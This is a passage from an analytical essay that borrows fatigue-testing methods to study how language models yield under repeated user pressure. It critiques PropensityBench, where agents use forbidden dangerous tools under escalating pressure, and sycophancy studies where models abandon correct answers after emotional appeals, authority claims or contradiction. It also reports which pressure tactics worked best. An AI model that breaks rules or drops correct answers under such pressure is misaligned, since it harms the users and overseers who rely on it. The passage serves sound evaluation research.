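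The experimenter can avoid this circularity by applying each message once to one set of questions, using the result to set the message's pressure level, and then applying it repeatedly to other questions. The curve could then be flat or falling, so a rising curve would be a real finding. The experimenter can also avoid the circularity by ranking the messages before seeing any replies.

### A ramp of pressure on agents

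*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) produced an unusually detailed ranking of this kind. It tested agents, which are language models that act through software tools, on 979 simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or spreading itself). Each job came with a safe tool and a dangerous one. The agent's instructions said that either tool could finish the job, but they forbade the dangerous one and described the harm it would do. In fact the safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish only by breaking the rule. The first use of the dangerous tool counted as failure.

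At level 0, the agent received only the task. Twelve messages of increasing severity could follow, all using one of six types of pressure. In the series about time, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. The senders also became more senior, from automated notifications to executives and board members. The agent had up to 12 turns at each level. If it gave up on the task, the next message came at once. The agent could see the entire history throughout. The run ended at the first misuse or after level 12.

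Averaged over 12 models, 18.6% of runs failed at level 0 and 46.9% had failed by the end of level 12. Every model failed some runs at level 0, from 2.2% for OpenAI's o3 to 57.8% for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Even level 0, which Sehwag and colleagues call zero pressure, put some pressure on the agents, because the safe tool's repeated errors also pushed them towards the forbidden tool.

The next table gives the average hazard at each level. The figures after level 0 are approximate because they combine the published failure totals with the published share of failures at each level.

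| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Levels 2–4 | Levels 5–8 | Levels 9–12 | Failed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 33.9% | 17.7% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 28.3% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 10.7% | 2.9% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 12.2% |
| o3 | 2.2% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 10.5% |

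The hazard peaked at level 0 or 1 for all five models, and for four of them it was below 1% per level by the end, when the messages were harshest. This doesn't mean harsh messages are harmless, because by level 9 the jobs on which a model gave in easily had already dropped out, and the model could also see its own record of holding firm.

The ramp confounds the level of pressure with the number of repetitions. By the time an agent reads the level 9 message, it has read eight milder ones and had up to 108 turns, many of them possibly spent on a tool that doesn't work. If it fails, the cause could be the severity of that message, the number of messages before it, or the accumulated errors. An engineer would have the same problem after raising the load on one axle until it broke and recording only the final load. Runs that started at level 9 and runs that repeated the level 1 message nine times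 would separate these explanations, but the benchmark's standard procedure includes neither.

Sehwag and colleagues also report "resilience", the average level at which failures occurred. This average leaves out the runs that never failed, which is the mistake of ignoring run-outs. It makes Claude Sonnet 4, which scores 1.8, look weaker than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scores 2.3, even though 88% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs survived all 12 messages and about half of Gemini 2.0 Flash's runs had failed by level 2.

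The timing of the failures gives some evidence that the pressure messages mattered. Sehwag and colleagues report that more than 90% of misuses by GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B came immediately after a pressure message. For Qwen 3 8B, that figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, since about three-quarters of its failures occurred at level 0, before the first pressure message. They may have counted the opening task as a pressure message. Even for GPT-4o, we can't tell from the timing whether it mattered how severe the message was or only that another one had arrived.

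The levels aren't comparable between types of pressure either. GPT-4o failed in 36% of runs when the messages threatened its own survival and in 55% when they described weakening oversight, although both series went through the same 12 levels. The dangerous tool's name could matter more than the pressure. The 12 messages together raised the failure rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 7.8% to 15.8%. When Sehwag and colleagues also gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings, the rate rose to 59.3%. The strength of a given level of pressure therefore depends on the situation in which the tester applies it.

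### A bare question and a flat contradiction

Starting a new conversation for each level of pressure separates the effect of strength from the effect of repetition. Jittham (2026) did this with two levels in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated. In one condition, the user then wrote "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer." In another, the user told the model it was wrong and asserted the opposite verdict.

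| Model | Changed after "Are you sure?" | Changed after the contradiction | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 15.5% | 11.5 | 1.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.0% | 21.0% | 15.0 | 1.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.5% | 26.0% | 18.5 | 1.47 |
| o3 | 8.5% | 24.5% | 16.0 | 1.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.5% | 31.5% | 22.0 | 1.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 11.0% | 34.0% | 23.0 | 1.43 |

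The contradiction had a stronger effect than the other message on every model, as an experimenter ranking the two would predict. The gap between the two messages was twice as large for DeepSeek V3 as for GPT-4.1 in percentage points, but nearly the same for all six models in log-odds (calculated from the published rates). If this held generally, a tester could place the two messages a fixed distance apart on a log-odds scale and use that scale for any model.

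However, Jittham's figures are too inconsistent to base a scale on. Each judgment has only two possible answers, so every change either abandons a correct answer or corrects a wrong one. On average, the models abandoned a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in about 6%, which would lower accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3 points. GPT-4.1's results are also inconsistent. It initially called only about 15 of the 200 reviews fabricated, so at most about 15 answers could change to "genuine". It changed 31 answers in total, so its share of "genuine" verdicts should have fallen slightly, but the reported share rose by four points.

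Jittham calls the contradiction a false claim, but the user contradicted the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Depending on the model, the answer was wrong in 27% to 49% of single-turn trials, and in those trials the user's claim was true. Some of the 15% to 34% of answers that changed were therefore corrections rather than failures.

### Answers that change without pressure

Jittham had no condition that asked for a second answer without expressing doubt, so some of the 4–11% of answers that changed after "Are you sure?" might have changed anyway. This is especially so because the task was hard and the models were right only 52–74% of the time.

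Huang and Cai measured such changes directly in 741 training checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of its training) from 30 open model lineages. In the neutral condition, the user only remarked that they had looked at the question again that evening. At the end of the first stage of training for OLMo-3 7B, an open model, the average probability of switching after this remark was 0.46. The opposing opinion added 0.24. A tester with no neutral condition would have measured about 0.70 and attributed all of it to pressure, nearly three times the real effect.

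Huang and Cai wrote the first verdict themselves and ran every account with both verdicts, so a model that ignored the supplied verdict would contradict it exactly half the time. The half-trained OLMo-3 7B's figure of 0.46 is near that rate, so it doesn't mean that the model kept abandoning its positions. The model was close to having no position to give up, which would make it an unsound specimen for a pressure test.

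Finished models also change answers without pressure. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed a question, an earlier answer and one line from a user, then the same text without the user's line. They measured the line's effect as the difference between the two rates of changed answers. Without the line, the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 26% on the deeper arithmetic problems. That is more than twice the highest rate Jittham found after "Are you sure?", although the tasks differ.

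### The order of messages depends on the model

Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays on 11 commercial models. Their main test used 240 moral scenarios and nine user lines. Some lines asserted the opposite verdict with varying confidence, and others disputed the answer without naming a verdict. The next table shows how many percentage points two of the lines added to the rate of changed verdicts, compared with the matched control.

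| Model | Fairly confident opposite opinion | Hedged dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The opinion was much stronger than the dispute for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5, while the dispute was much stronger for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the order reverses, no single ranking of these two messages is correct for all four models, and neither a log-odds scale nor a larger sample can change that. Across ten of the models, susceptibility to opinions was practically unrelated to susceptibility to disputes (average rank correlation −0.01). Jittham's contradiction combined a dispute with an opposite opinion, which may be why it was the stronger message for every model.

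Rankings based on how forceful a message sounds did no better. The effect of an opinion didn't grow steadily with the confidence the user expressed. Two insulting lines, which an experimenter might well have placed at the top of the scale, moved the models less than the polite disputes did.

The answer format also affects how models rank. When Huang and Zhang changed how models had to state their final verdict, the ranking under opinions stayed fairly stable (correlations of 0.78–0.93 between formats), but the ranking under disputes changed much more (0.30–0.63). A calibration therefore has to use the same model and answer format as the test that relies on it.

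It may also not hold after the model is updated. Huang and Cai found that models trained from the same base gave in on different items. They predicted how strongly pressure would affect Tülu-3 8B on each item, first from the model's behaviour without pressure. Adding results from its preceding training stage removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding results from another model trained from the same base removed 19%.

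### Undecided and certain items

The effect of a message also depends on how certain the model already is. Huang and Zhang sampled each model's verdict on each scenario 21 times before applying pressure. They treated a scenario as certain if all 21 verdicts agreed and as near the model's boundary if at least four disagreed with the majority.

The opposite opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by about 40 percentage points more on items near the boundary than on items with certain verdicts. For the hedged dispute, the gap was about 37 points. For Claude Sonnet 5, the opposite opinion raised the rate by 92 points on its ten items near the boundary and by 17.5 points on its items with certain verdicts.

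A constant shift in log-odds could produce much of this difference. A shift of 2 raises a 50% probability to 88% but a 1% probability to only 7%. Items near the boundary may be easier to flip because they start closer to the other answer, even if the message shifts the log-odds of every item equally.

The models sometimes changed answers even when they were certain. In the three models that opinions influenced most, items answered with certainty accounted for about half of the total effect because there were so many of them. Each model was certain on between 175 and 223 of the 240 items. A tester who looked for safe levels of pressure only among firmly held answers would still find many flips.

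Some of the items labeled "certain" may also have been less settled than the samples suggested. Huang and Zhang point out that 21 identical verdicts are compatible with a probability of up to 13% for the other answer.

Claude Opus 5 was the exception, as neither the opinion nor the dispute had a measurable effect on it, even on items near its boundary. Of the models in these experiments, it is the best candidate for one under pressure below its endurance limit, but the result covers only one application of each message. The test measured changes in moral verdicts, which Huang and Zhang don't treat as right or wrong, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a failure.

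### A reported threshold for stability

*Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) does report a threshold above which models remain stable, and describes a "robustness cliff" with boundaries at about 0.4 and 0.7. The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama 3 8B on ethical dilemmas. Another language model rewrote each dilemma to add urgency, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception or a conflict of interest, and each further round added more. As in PropensityBench, pressure and repetition increase together, so their effects are confounded.

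The two boundaries are values of a robustness score at the start of the test, not levels of pressure. A program calculates the score partly by looking for risky recommendations and phrases of refusal in the reply. Jamshidi and colleagues report that replies starting below 0.4 scored near zero after further pressure, while those starting above 0.7 stayed high. In fatigue terms, this compares weak specimens with strong ones but doesn't identify a load that either could withstand indefinitely.

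Jamshidi and colleagues sorted the starting scores into three ranges, 0 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 1. The thresholds they report are exactly the edges of these ranges, although they describe the thresholds as estimates from data. They call the ranges quantiles, which would mean that the edges reflect how the starting scores were distributed, not where the models' behaviour changed. They mention confidence intervals centred near 0.4 and 0.7 but give no widths.

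The published results don't establish the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7. The table that should describe the three ranges has algebraic symbols in place of the means and standard deviations, and the paper never states how many dilemmas or rounds the test used. Two other tables rank the models in opposite orders. Llama 3 8B has a higher average robustness than GPT-4o in one (0.62 against 0.46) and a much lower one in the other (0.54 against 0.93). The paper presents the thresholds as measurements, whereas the researchers openly chose a separate tolerance for how far a model may drift between rounds. Even if the evidence did establish the thresholds, they wouldn't amount to an endurance limit.

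### What one application can establish

Applying a message once can rule out an endurance limit at that level of pressure. If a model abandons more correct answers after the message than after the matched control, the message's hazard is already above zero on the first repetition. The result is also the first point on the survival curve for that level.

Applying a message once can't confirm an endurance limit, even if no conversation fails. If a message caused no failures in 240 conversations about different questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%, with 95% confidence. If that were the hazard on every turn, about 22% of conversations would fail within 20 turns. The hazard could also rise after the first turn, as it seems to have done for GPT-5.6 Terra on SPINE's stereotype questions.

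Calibrating a message in log-odds doesn't solve this problem, because the calibration measures only the jump that the first message causes. In the log-odds model of accumulation, the outcome depends on how much each further exchange adds or subtracts. One message could cause a large jump at once and nothing afterwards, while another could cause hardly any jump at first but a small step on every later turn. The message with the large jump would look worse in a single-turn test, but the other could cause more failures over a long conversation.

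Models can also change their answers without pressure, which affects what a limit can mean. If a model has a 2% chance of switching its answer each time someone asks again, about half of its conversations will include a switch by turn 35, even without pressure. Under the strict definition, no level would then be safe, including zero. A tester can still look for a level of pressure that does not raise the hazard above that of the control on any turn. This requires applying pressure repeatedly at a fixed level and running control conversations of the same length.

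## Whether different pressures add up

A pressure-life curve describes one kind of pressure at a fixed level, but users mix different kinds. Someone arguing with a chatbot may doubt an answer, cite an expert and then complain of feeling insulted. Nobody could test every mixture, since even eight different messages can come in 40,320 orders. Engineers face the same problem with bridges and aircraft, and they usually test each load separately and add up the results.

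### The damage sum

The rule for adding dates from the 1920s, when Palmgren proposed it, and became widely known through Miner in 1945. With n cycles applied at each load, and a life of N cycles under that load alone, the damage sum is:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

The Palmgren–Miner rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. In *Cumulative Damage and Life Prediction Models for High-Cycle Fatigue of Metals*, Hectors and De Waele (2021) call it the universal standard for fatigue design, and European and British standards for steel structures include it. Meeker and colleagues say such models are a main use of stress-life estimates.

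Suppose half of conversations fail within 20 turns if the user only appeals to authority, and within eight turns if the user only appeals to emotion. Ten appeals to authority use up 10/20 of the median life, and four appeals to emotion use up 4/8. These fractions add up to 1, so the rule predicts that half the conversations will have failed after these 14 turns. It predicts the same for 15 appeals to authority and two appeals to emotion.

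A user who alternates the two kinds of appeal adds 1/20 + 1/8, or 0.175, with every pair of messages, which gives a median life of about 11.4 turns. Under the rule, the median life for a mixture always falls between the median lives for each kind alone. If alternating appeals made half the conversations fail within six turns, sooner than emotional appeals alone, the two kinds would be strengthening each other.

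### Why agreement would not prove wear

The name "damage sum" suggests that something wears out, but the rule also holds when nothing does. Suppose each kind of pressure has a constant hazard h, the chance of failure on the next repetition. If N is the median life, then (1 − h)^N = 0.5, so each repetition leaves a share 0.5^(1/N) of conversations intact. After n₁ repetitions of one kind and n₂ of another, the share intact is

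0.5^(n₁/N₁) × 0.5^(n₂/N₂) = 0.5^D

In the example, the hazard is 3.4% for an appeal to authority and 8.3% for an emotional appeal. Half the conversations have failed by the time the damage sum reaches 1, as the rule predicts, even though no message affects later ones. The same calculation applies to repeated fresh attempts at one request, where nothing can carry over from one attempt to the next.

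The rule can hold just as well when conversations do wear down. For example, if the hazard rises with the damage sum D so that the share of conversations still intact is 0.5^(D³), half have still failed when D reaches 1. The share intact differs from the case without wear before and after that point.

| Damage sum | Share intact, constant hazards | Share intact, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 99% |
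| 0.5 | 71% | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.4% |

A tester who checked only whether half the conversations had failed at D = 1 would therefore learn nothing about wear. The damage sum at failure would also vary widely between conversations. With constant hazards, one in ten fails before the sum reaches 0.15 and one in ten lasts beyond 3.3, so a single failure at 0.3 is not evidence against the rule.

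A mixture of questions can also break the rule even when the messages don't interact. Suppose that appeals to authority have a hazard of 20% on half the questions and 1% on the other half, and that emotional appeals have the same two hazards. Either kind alone has a median life of about 10.4 turns. If both kinds work best on the same questions, five messages of each kind leave 51% of conversations intact, about what the rule predicts. If each kind works best on the questions where the other is weak, five of each leave only 31% intact, and half the conversations fail after just three of each, at a damage sum of about 0.6. A tester might wrongly conclude that authority and emotion reinforce each other within a conversation, when they only work best on different questions.

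### What happens when engineers vary the load

Applying the rule requires three assumptions that metals violate: the order of the loads doesn't matter, different kinds of load don't interact, and loads below the endurance limit do no damage. The third assumption is needed because N is infinite below the limit, which makes n/N zero.

Hectors and De Waele describe a survey in which Schütz found large differences between predicted and measured lives. Parts tended to last longer than predicted when low loads came first, and to break sooner than predicted when high loads came first. For random loads, the predicted life was often at least ten times the measured life, so parts broke at a damage sum of 0.1 or less.

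The order of loads matters because the same load can have different effects at different stages of a metal's life. The double linear damage rule, which Manson proposed in 1966, divides that life into two phases, one in which a crack starts and one in which it grows. In the invented example that follows, a crack starts early in the metal's life under a high load, but only after most of its life has passed under a low load.

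| Load | Cycles to start a crack | Cycles to grow it until fracture | Total life |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Low | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

If 5,000 cycles at the high load come first, they start a crack and grow it 37.5% of the way to failure. The metal then breaks after only 62,500 cycles at the low load, at a damage sum of 0.56. If 500,000 cycles at the low load come first, they get only 56% of the way to starting a crack. The metal then breaks after another 8,889 cycles at the high load, at a damage sum of 1.39. In Manson and Halford's comparison with experiments, the Palmgren–Miner rule overestimated lives by 37% on average and the double linear rule by 12%.

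When a metal already has a crack, a single overload makes the crack grow faster briefly, then more slowly for a long time, because it leaves the metal around the crack's tip compressed. The same load can therefore shorten or lengthen the metal's remaining life, depending on when and how often it is applied.

Changing the direction of the load can also matter, and it is closer to switching between kinds of pressure than changing the load's strength is. Hectors and De Waele describe a study in which researchers pulled and pushed stainless steel and then twisted it, or twisted it first. The steel failed sooner than every damage rule the researchers tried had predicted. They suspected that switching direction had changed the steel's hardness, but they ran few tests and the results scattered widely.

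A load that would never break a sound specimen can still lengthen a crack that a larger load has made, so engineers often extend the stress-life curve below the supposed limit. Suppose life is inversely proportional to the fifth power of stress until the curve levels off at 10 million cycles. For a load 20% below that level, the original rule gives an infinite life. Continuing the curve at the same slope gives about 31 million cycles, and Haibach's method, which uses a shallower slope, gives about 75 million. Hectors and De Waele report that both corrections still predicted lives that were too long in most experiments with varying loads.

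### Counting irregular loads

An axle on a rough road goes through large and small swings in no regular pattern, so an engineer has to decide what counts as one cycle before adding anything up. Endo and Matsuishi developed the usual method, rainflow counting, in Japan in 1968. In one version, the engineer looks at four turning points in a row. If the middle two lie within the range of the outer two, the engineer counts the swing between the middle two as a complete cycle, deletes those two points and continues.

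A load might rise from 0 to 10, fall to 4, rise to 7 and fall back to 0. Rainflow counting treats the swing between 4 and 7 as a small interruption of the long fall from 10 to 0, so it gives one cycle of size 3 and one of size 10. An engineer who counted each rise or fall as half a cycle would split the long fall into falls of 6 and 7. If damage grew with the fifth power of the swing, the calculated damage would then be 62% of the rainflow figure.

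The method works because metal, after a small interruption, resumes its earlier path of stress and strain. Nobody has established a similar rule for conversations. If a user objects, asks for a recipe and objects again, the second objection might continue the earlier pressure or start almost afresh. A single message might also combine an appeal to authority with an insult. SPINE, the 25-turn benchmark, avoids such mixed messages by limiting its simulated user to one tactic and one sentence per turn.

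### Tests that raise the load in steps

Engineers sometimes save time by raising the load on the same specimen at planned moments. This requires a rule relating life under one load to life under the next. The usual choice is the cumulative exposure model, which Nelson set out in 1980. According to *Robust Rao-type tests for step-stress accelerated life-tests under interval-monitoring* (2024), the model assumes that remaining life depends only on the current load and the share of units that have failed so far, regardless of how the earlier wear built up.

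In the constant-hazard example, 29% of conversations have failed after ten appeals to authority. Emotional appeals alone would have caused the same share to fail after four turns. The model therefore continues from turn 4 on the curve for emotional appeals, and after four more turns half of all conversations have failed. The damage sum gives the same answer.

Martín (2026), in *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model*, writes the constant-hazard case as

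F(t) = 1 − e^(−u(t))

Here F(t) is the share that has failed by time t, and u(t) is the exposure, found by multiplying the time spent at each load by the failure rate at that load and adding the results. Two rival models of stepped tests make identical predictions in this constant-hazard case, so such data cannot show which one is right.

The predictions differ when the hazard changes. Suppose the hazard stays constant for appeals to authority but rises for emotional appeals, with a share of 0.5^((n/8)³) of conversations intact after n emotional appeals. The median life under emotional appeals is still eight turns. The table shows how many emotional appeals must follow ten appeals to authority before half the conversations have failed.

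| Assumption | Emotional appeals needed |
|---|---|
| Damage sum | 4.0 |
| Cumulative exposure | 1.7 |
| No effect of one kind on the other | 6.3 |

Emotional appeals alone would take 6.3 turns to make 29% of conversations fail. The cumulative exposure model treats the ten appeals to authority as equivalent to those 6.3 turns, so only 1.7 remain. If the appeals to authority have no effect on how the model responds to emotional ones, the emotional appeals start from the beginning of their own curve. Engineers have a reason to carry wear over from one load to the next, because any load can lengthen a crack. It is an open question whether ten appeals to authority leave a model more vulnerable to emotional ones.

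Small tests would often fail to settle whether different pressures add up. Martín cites an analysis of a stepped test with 100 units in which four different distributions of lifetimes all passed the usual check, Pearson's chi-squared test, with p-values from 0.67 to 0.80. SPINE also used samples of 100, running that many conversations per model on each set of questions. Pearson's test ignores the order of the time periods, although a wrong statistical model typically produces a run of small errors in the same direction. Martín's alternative adds up the errors over time and detected wrong lifetime distributions more often in simulations.

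Kannan and Kundu (2018), in *Simple Step-Stress Models with a Cure Fraction*, object that the cumulative exposure model makes the hazard jump when the load changes. They instead use a model with a continuous hazard and include a share of cases that never fail. Their objection is weaker for a conversation, because a new message changes the AI's input all at once.

PropensityBench's ramp is also a stepped test, but the messages it sends agents always go from mild to severe, so it can't show whether the reverse order would have produced more failures.

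### Authority and social pressure change places

The damage sum gives each kind of pressure a single life N, regardless of where it comes in the conversation. But Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) found in *Talked Out of the Truth* that the strength of a message can depend heavily on its position. They gave five models 462 questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs that invite stereotypes. On the questions a model had answered correctly without pressure, a user then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways, such as claiming authority or saying that other people agreed.

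In one setting, the claim came with the question, and in the other it came in the next message, after the model had answered. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer.

| Model | Authority, with question | Social, with question | Authority, after answer | Social, after answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51% | 39% | 47% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 38% | 43% | 56% |
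| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 15% | 26% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 65% | 69% | 57% | 67% |
| Grok 4.2 | 39% | 39% | 1% | 14% |
| Average | 45% | 40% | 35% | 41% |

On average, authority was stronger when it came with the question, and social pressure was stronger after the model had answered. Islam and colleagues describe this as a reversal under repeated pressure. But each conversation contained only one pressure message, so the experiment compares two positions for that message and doesn't measure repetition.

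Several models also showed no reversal. Authority stayed ahead for GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and social pressure was ahead in both settings for Mistral Small 4. Most of the change in the averages comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.2. Islam and colleagues found statistical support for the reversal in the pooled results, but they tried alternative wordings only when the claim came with the question, so the ranking of pressures when it came after an answer could depend on their exact wording.

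Even so, the results show how measuring N can go wrong. An appeal to authority changed 39% of Grok 4.2's answers in one position and 1% in the other. A tester who measured its strength alongside the question and used the result in a damage sum for later turns would be wrong by a large factor. The effect of position also depended on the kind of question. On pathology slides, the reasoning of three models showed signs of giving in more often when the claim came after their answer. On the other three sets of questions, the later claim had less effect over all the models taken together.

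### Which tactics weakened models in SPINE

SPINE comes closer to a mixed load, because its simulated user could draw on 24 tactics over 25 turns. Tang and colleagues recorded the tactic used on each of 15,771 turns, across six models, and whether the judge's score for the model's position fell from the previous turn.

| Group of tactics | Turns | Score fell, all questions | Score fell, false presuppositions | Score fell, stereotypes |
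|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeals | 2,799 | 44.3% | 58.7% | 37.3% |
| Appeals to credibility | 4,516 | 25.6% | 33.1% | 21.8% |
| Plain disagreement | 2,219 | 21.6% | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| Faulty logic | 6,237 | 20.0% | 25.2% | 16.9% |

Emotional appeals preceded a fall in the score about twice as often as plain disagreement did, but the rate varied widely by tactic. When the user said that the exchange made them feel stupid or dismissed, the score fell on 80% of turns about false presuppositions and 64% of turns about stereotypes. When the user called their own belief the more hopeful view, the figures were 39% and 14%, and the figure for stereotypes was lower than for plain disagreement. A single life for "emotional appeals" would average over tactics whose rates differ by a factor of two to five.

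These percentages don't show what the tactics caused, because the simulated user chose each one after reading the model's last reply. If the user tended to express hurt after a firm refusal, that tactic would look stronger because the score had more room to fall than after a reply that had already conceded most of the point. Tactics the user saved for late turns would look weaker because it used them mostly on the questions and models that had resisted longest. Choosing the tactic at random on each turn would remove both problems.

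A fall in the score can mean that a model went from rejecting the false claim outright to stating the correct fact politely, which isn't a failure. The percentages therefore can't be used in a damage sum, which needs the life under each tactic, or how many repetitions it takes to cause a failure. To measure those lives, a tester would have to repeat each tactic alone until conversations failed, but in SPINE the user has to make a new argument every turn.

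DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in 81% of conversations instead of 92% when Tang and colleagues cut the available tactics to four, which they treat as a sign that variety adds to the pressure. But the four remaining tactics (expressing confusion, restating the claim, citing personal experience and challenging the answer directly) included no emotional appeals, which seemed to be the most effective tactics. The damage sum would therefore predict a longer life even if variety had no effect of its own.

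### One message repeated or eight different ones

A cleaner test of variety uses the same messages in both conditions. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 700 multiple-choice questions and challenged their correct answers for eight rounds. In the repeated series, each of eight messages had its own conversation, in which the user sent it eight times. In the varied series, the user sent each of the eight messages once, in shuffled order.

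Even if the messages don't interact, the varied series should produce more failures than the repeated series do on average. Suppose two messages have constant hazards of 5% and 30% per round. After eight rounds of the mild message alone, 66% of conversations are intact, and after eight of the strong one, 6%, which averages 36%. After four rounds of each, only 20% are intact. The strong message causes most of its failures in the first few rounds, so repeating it after that adds few more. A higher failure rate in the varied series would therefore not show that variety itself weakens a model.

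Li and colleagues write that accuracy stayed relatively stable when the user repeated one message and shifted much more when the messages varied. This difference is less clear in their published figures.

| Model | Repeated, round 1 | Repeated, round 8 | Varied, round 1 | Varied, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 69% | 75% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 48% | 77% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 48% | 54% | 33% |
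| Qwen 2.5 Max | 67% | 58% | 67% | 59% |
| Mistral Large | 40% | 31% | 58% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67% | 30% | 56% | 34% |

Five of the six models ended with higher accuracy in the varied series. Variety alone can't explain this, because some of the gaps, including an 18-point gap for Mistral Large, already existed in round 1, when the user had sent only one message in either series. From round 1 to round 8, accuracy fell more in the varied series for four models and less for two. The extra loss was large only for Llama 3.3 70B.

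The figures for individual rounds raise a further doubt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy dropped to 48% in round 4 of the repeated series and recovered to 60% in round 5. In the varied series, it dropped to 49% and recovered to 64% in the same rounds. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell sharply in round 6 of both. Repeating one message wouldn't explain a dip in a particular round. The dips may match because the columns for the repeated series list the eight messages instead of the eight rounds, and the varied series used the messages in that order. If so, the comparison would be little evidence about the effect of repetition.

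Accuracy also counts answers that became wrong and were later corrected, so it isn't a survival curve. To check the damage sum, a tester would need to know the round in which the model first fails under each message alone and under the mixture.

### How much the order could matter

None of these experiments compares the same messages in opposite orders. Li and colleagues shuffled theirs, which is meant to cancel the effect of order and so can't measure it. The effect could be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that the log-odds of failing start at −5, that each emotional appeal raises them by 0.3 for the rest of the conversation, and that a polite doubt leaves them unchanged. The median conversation would last about 103 turns under polite doubts alone and about 11 under emotional appeals alone. Ten of each add up to a damage sum of about 1, so the rule predicts that half the conversations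 will fail.

The model fails 83% of the time when the emotional appeals come first, but only 42% of the time when the ten doubts do, because the appeals raise the chance that each doubt causes a failure from 0.7% to 12%. Cracks have a similar effect on metal, making it more likely to break under a small load.

A crude early attempt might instead draw an explicit refusal, which stays in the context and could make later refusals more likely, much as an overload slows the growth of a crack. Wolf and colleagues' theory of prompts allows for this effect, but no experiment described here has measured it by following a harsh message with mild ones.

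There is equally little evidence that different kinds of pressure interact. *Time-To-Inconsistency* linked abrupt changes between messages to a higher hazard, but the content of the messages could explain this. If the change itself were the cause, alternating two kinds of pressure would do more harm than applying them in two blocks, whereas the damage sum predicts the same harm either way.

No one has directly tested the assumption that loads below a limit are harmless. A test would require finding a level of pressure that causes no extra failures in a fresh conversation, then applying it after a model has already made a partial concession. The models in SPINE often recovered from such concessions, but the user kept changing arguments. Their recovery therefore doesn't show whether a plain "Are you sure?" would have been enough to make a model concede fully after a stronger appeal had won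 a partial concession.

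## How to measure a full curve

To measure a full pressure-life curve, an experimenter has to test several levels of pressure, holding each level constant and repeating the pressure enough times for many conversations to fail. No published experiment appears to have done this with pressure from a user, although several have done part of it.

### The nearest published experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues came closest to measuring a full curve. In their game, a model can take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. They gave each model a persona whose desire for the reward had one of four strengths, and kept the persona fixed for the whole run. Compared with a persona that had no stated desire, a craving persona had about 4.2 times the odds of taking the small reward at any step. A persona that liked the reward had 1.9 times the odds, and a neutral one 1.1 times. They did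 84,540 runs over eight models, or about 165 for each combination of model and conditions.

This is a graded, constant load with many repetitions, but the load is a temptation written into the instructions rather than a user arguing against a correct answer. Every run also used the same game, which is like fatigue-testing a single specimen design very precisely, so the results can't show how a model would behave on other tasks. The companion study *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) applies the same kind of survival analysis to the same choice.

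In the late steps, 20% of the models' explanations for taking the reward mentioned fatigue or depletion. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely repeating the way people talk about waiting, so these explanations aren't evidence of wear.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) uses real disagreement from a user, at three strengths. In some conversations the strength rises over three turns, and in others the user applies one strength only once. Comparing the two shows whether starting with milder messages changes the effect of the strongest one. But only one type of pressure, persistence, repeats a single statement, and it does so for five turns. The design therefore doesn't give a separate life for each strength.

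### A proposed test

The plan below proposes a test design for one model and one kind of pressure, with sample sizes chosen by judgement. Meeker and colleagues write that even for metals, engineers still need practical methods for deciding how many stress levels and specimens make a test efficient.

The tester first fixes the model version, its instructions and its sampling settings. Fixing the version can be difficult with commercial models. Tang and colleagues spent about ten days testing a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro that had no fixed snapshot. If a provider updates a model halfway through a test, the early and late conversations come from different versions. Running conversations at all pressure levels in a single random order keeps such an update from looking like an effect of pressure. Sampling settings also affect comparisons between models. In *BeliefScope* (2026), several differences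 between a Qwen and a Llama model shrank once both used the same rule for choosing words.

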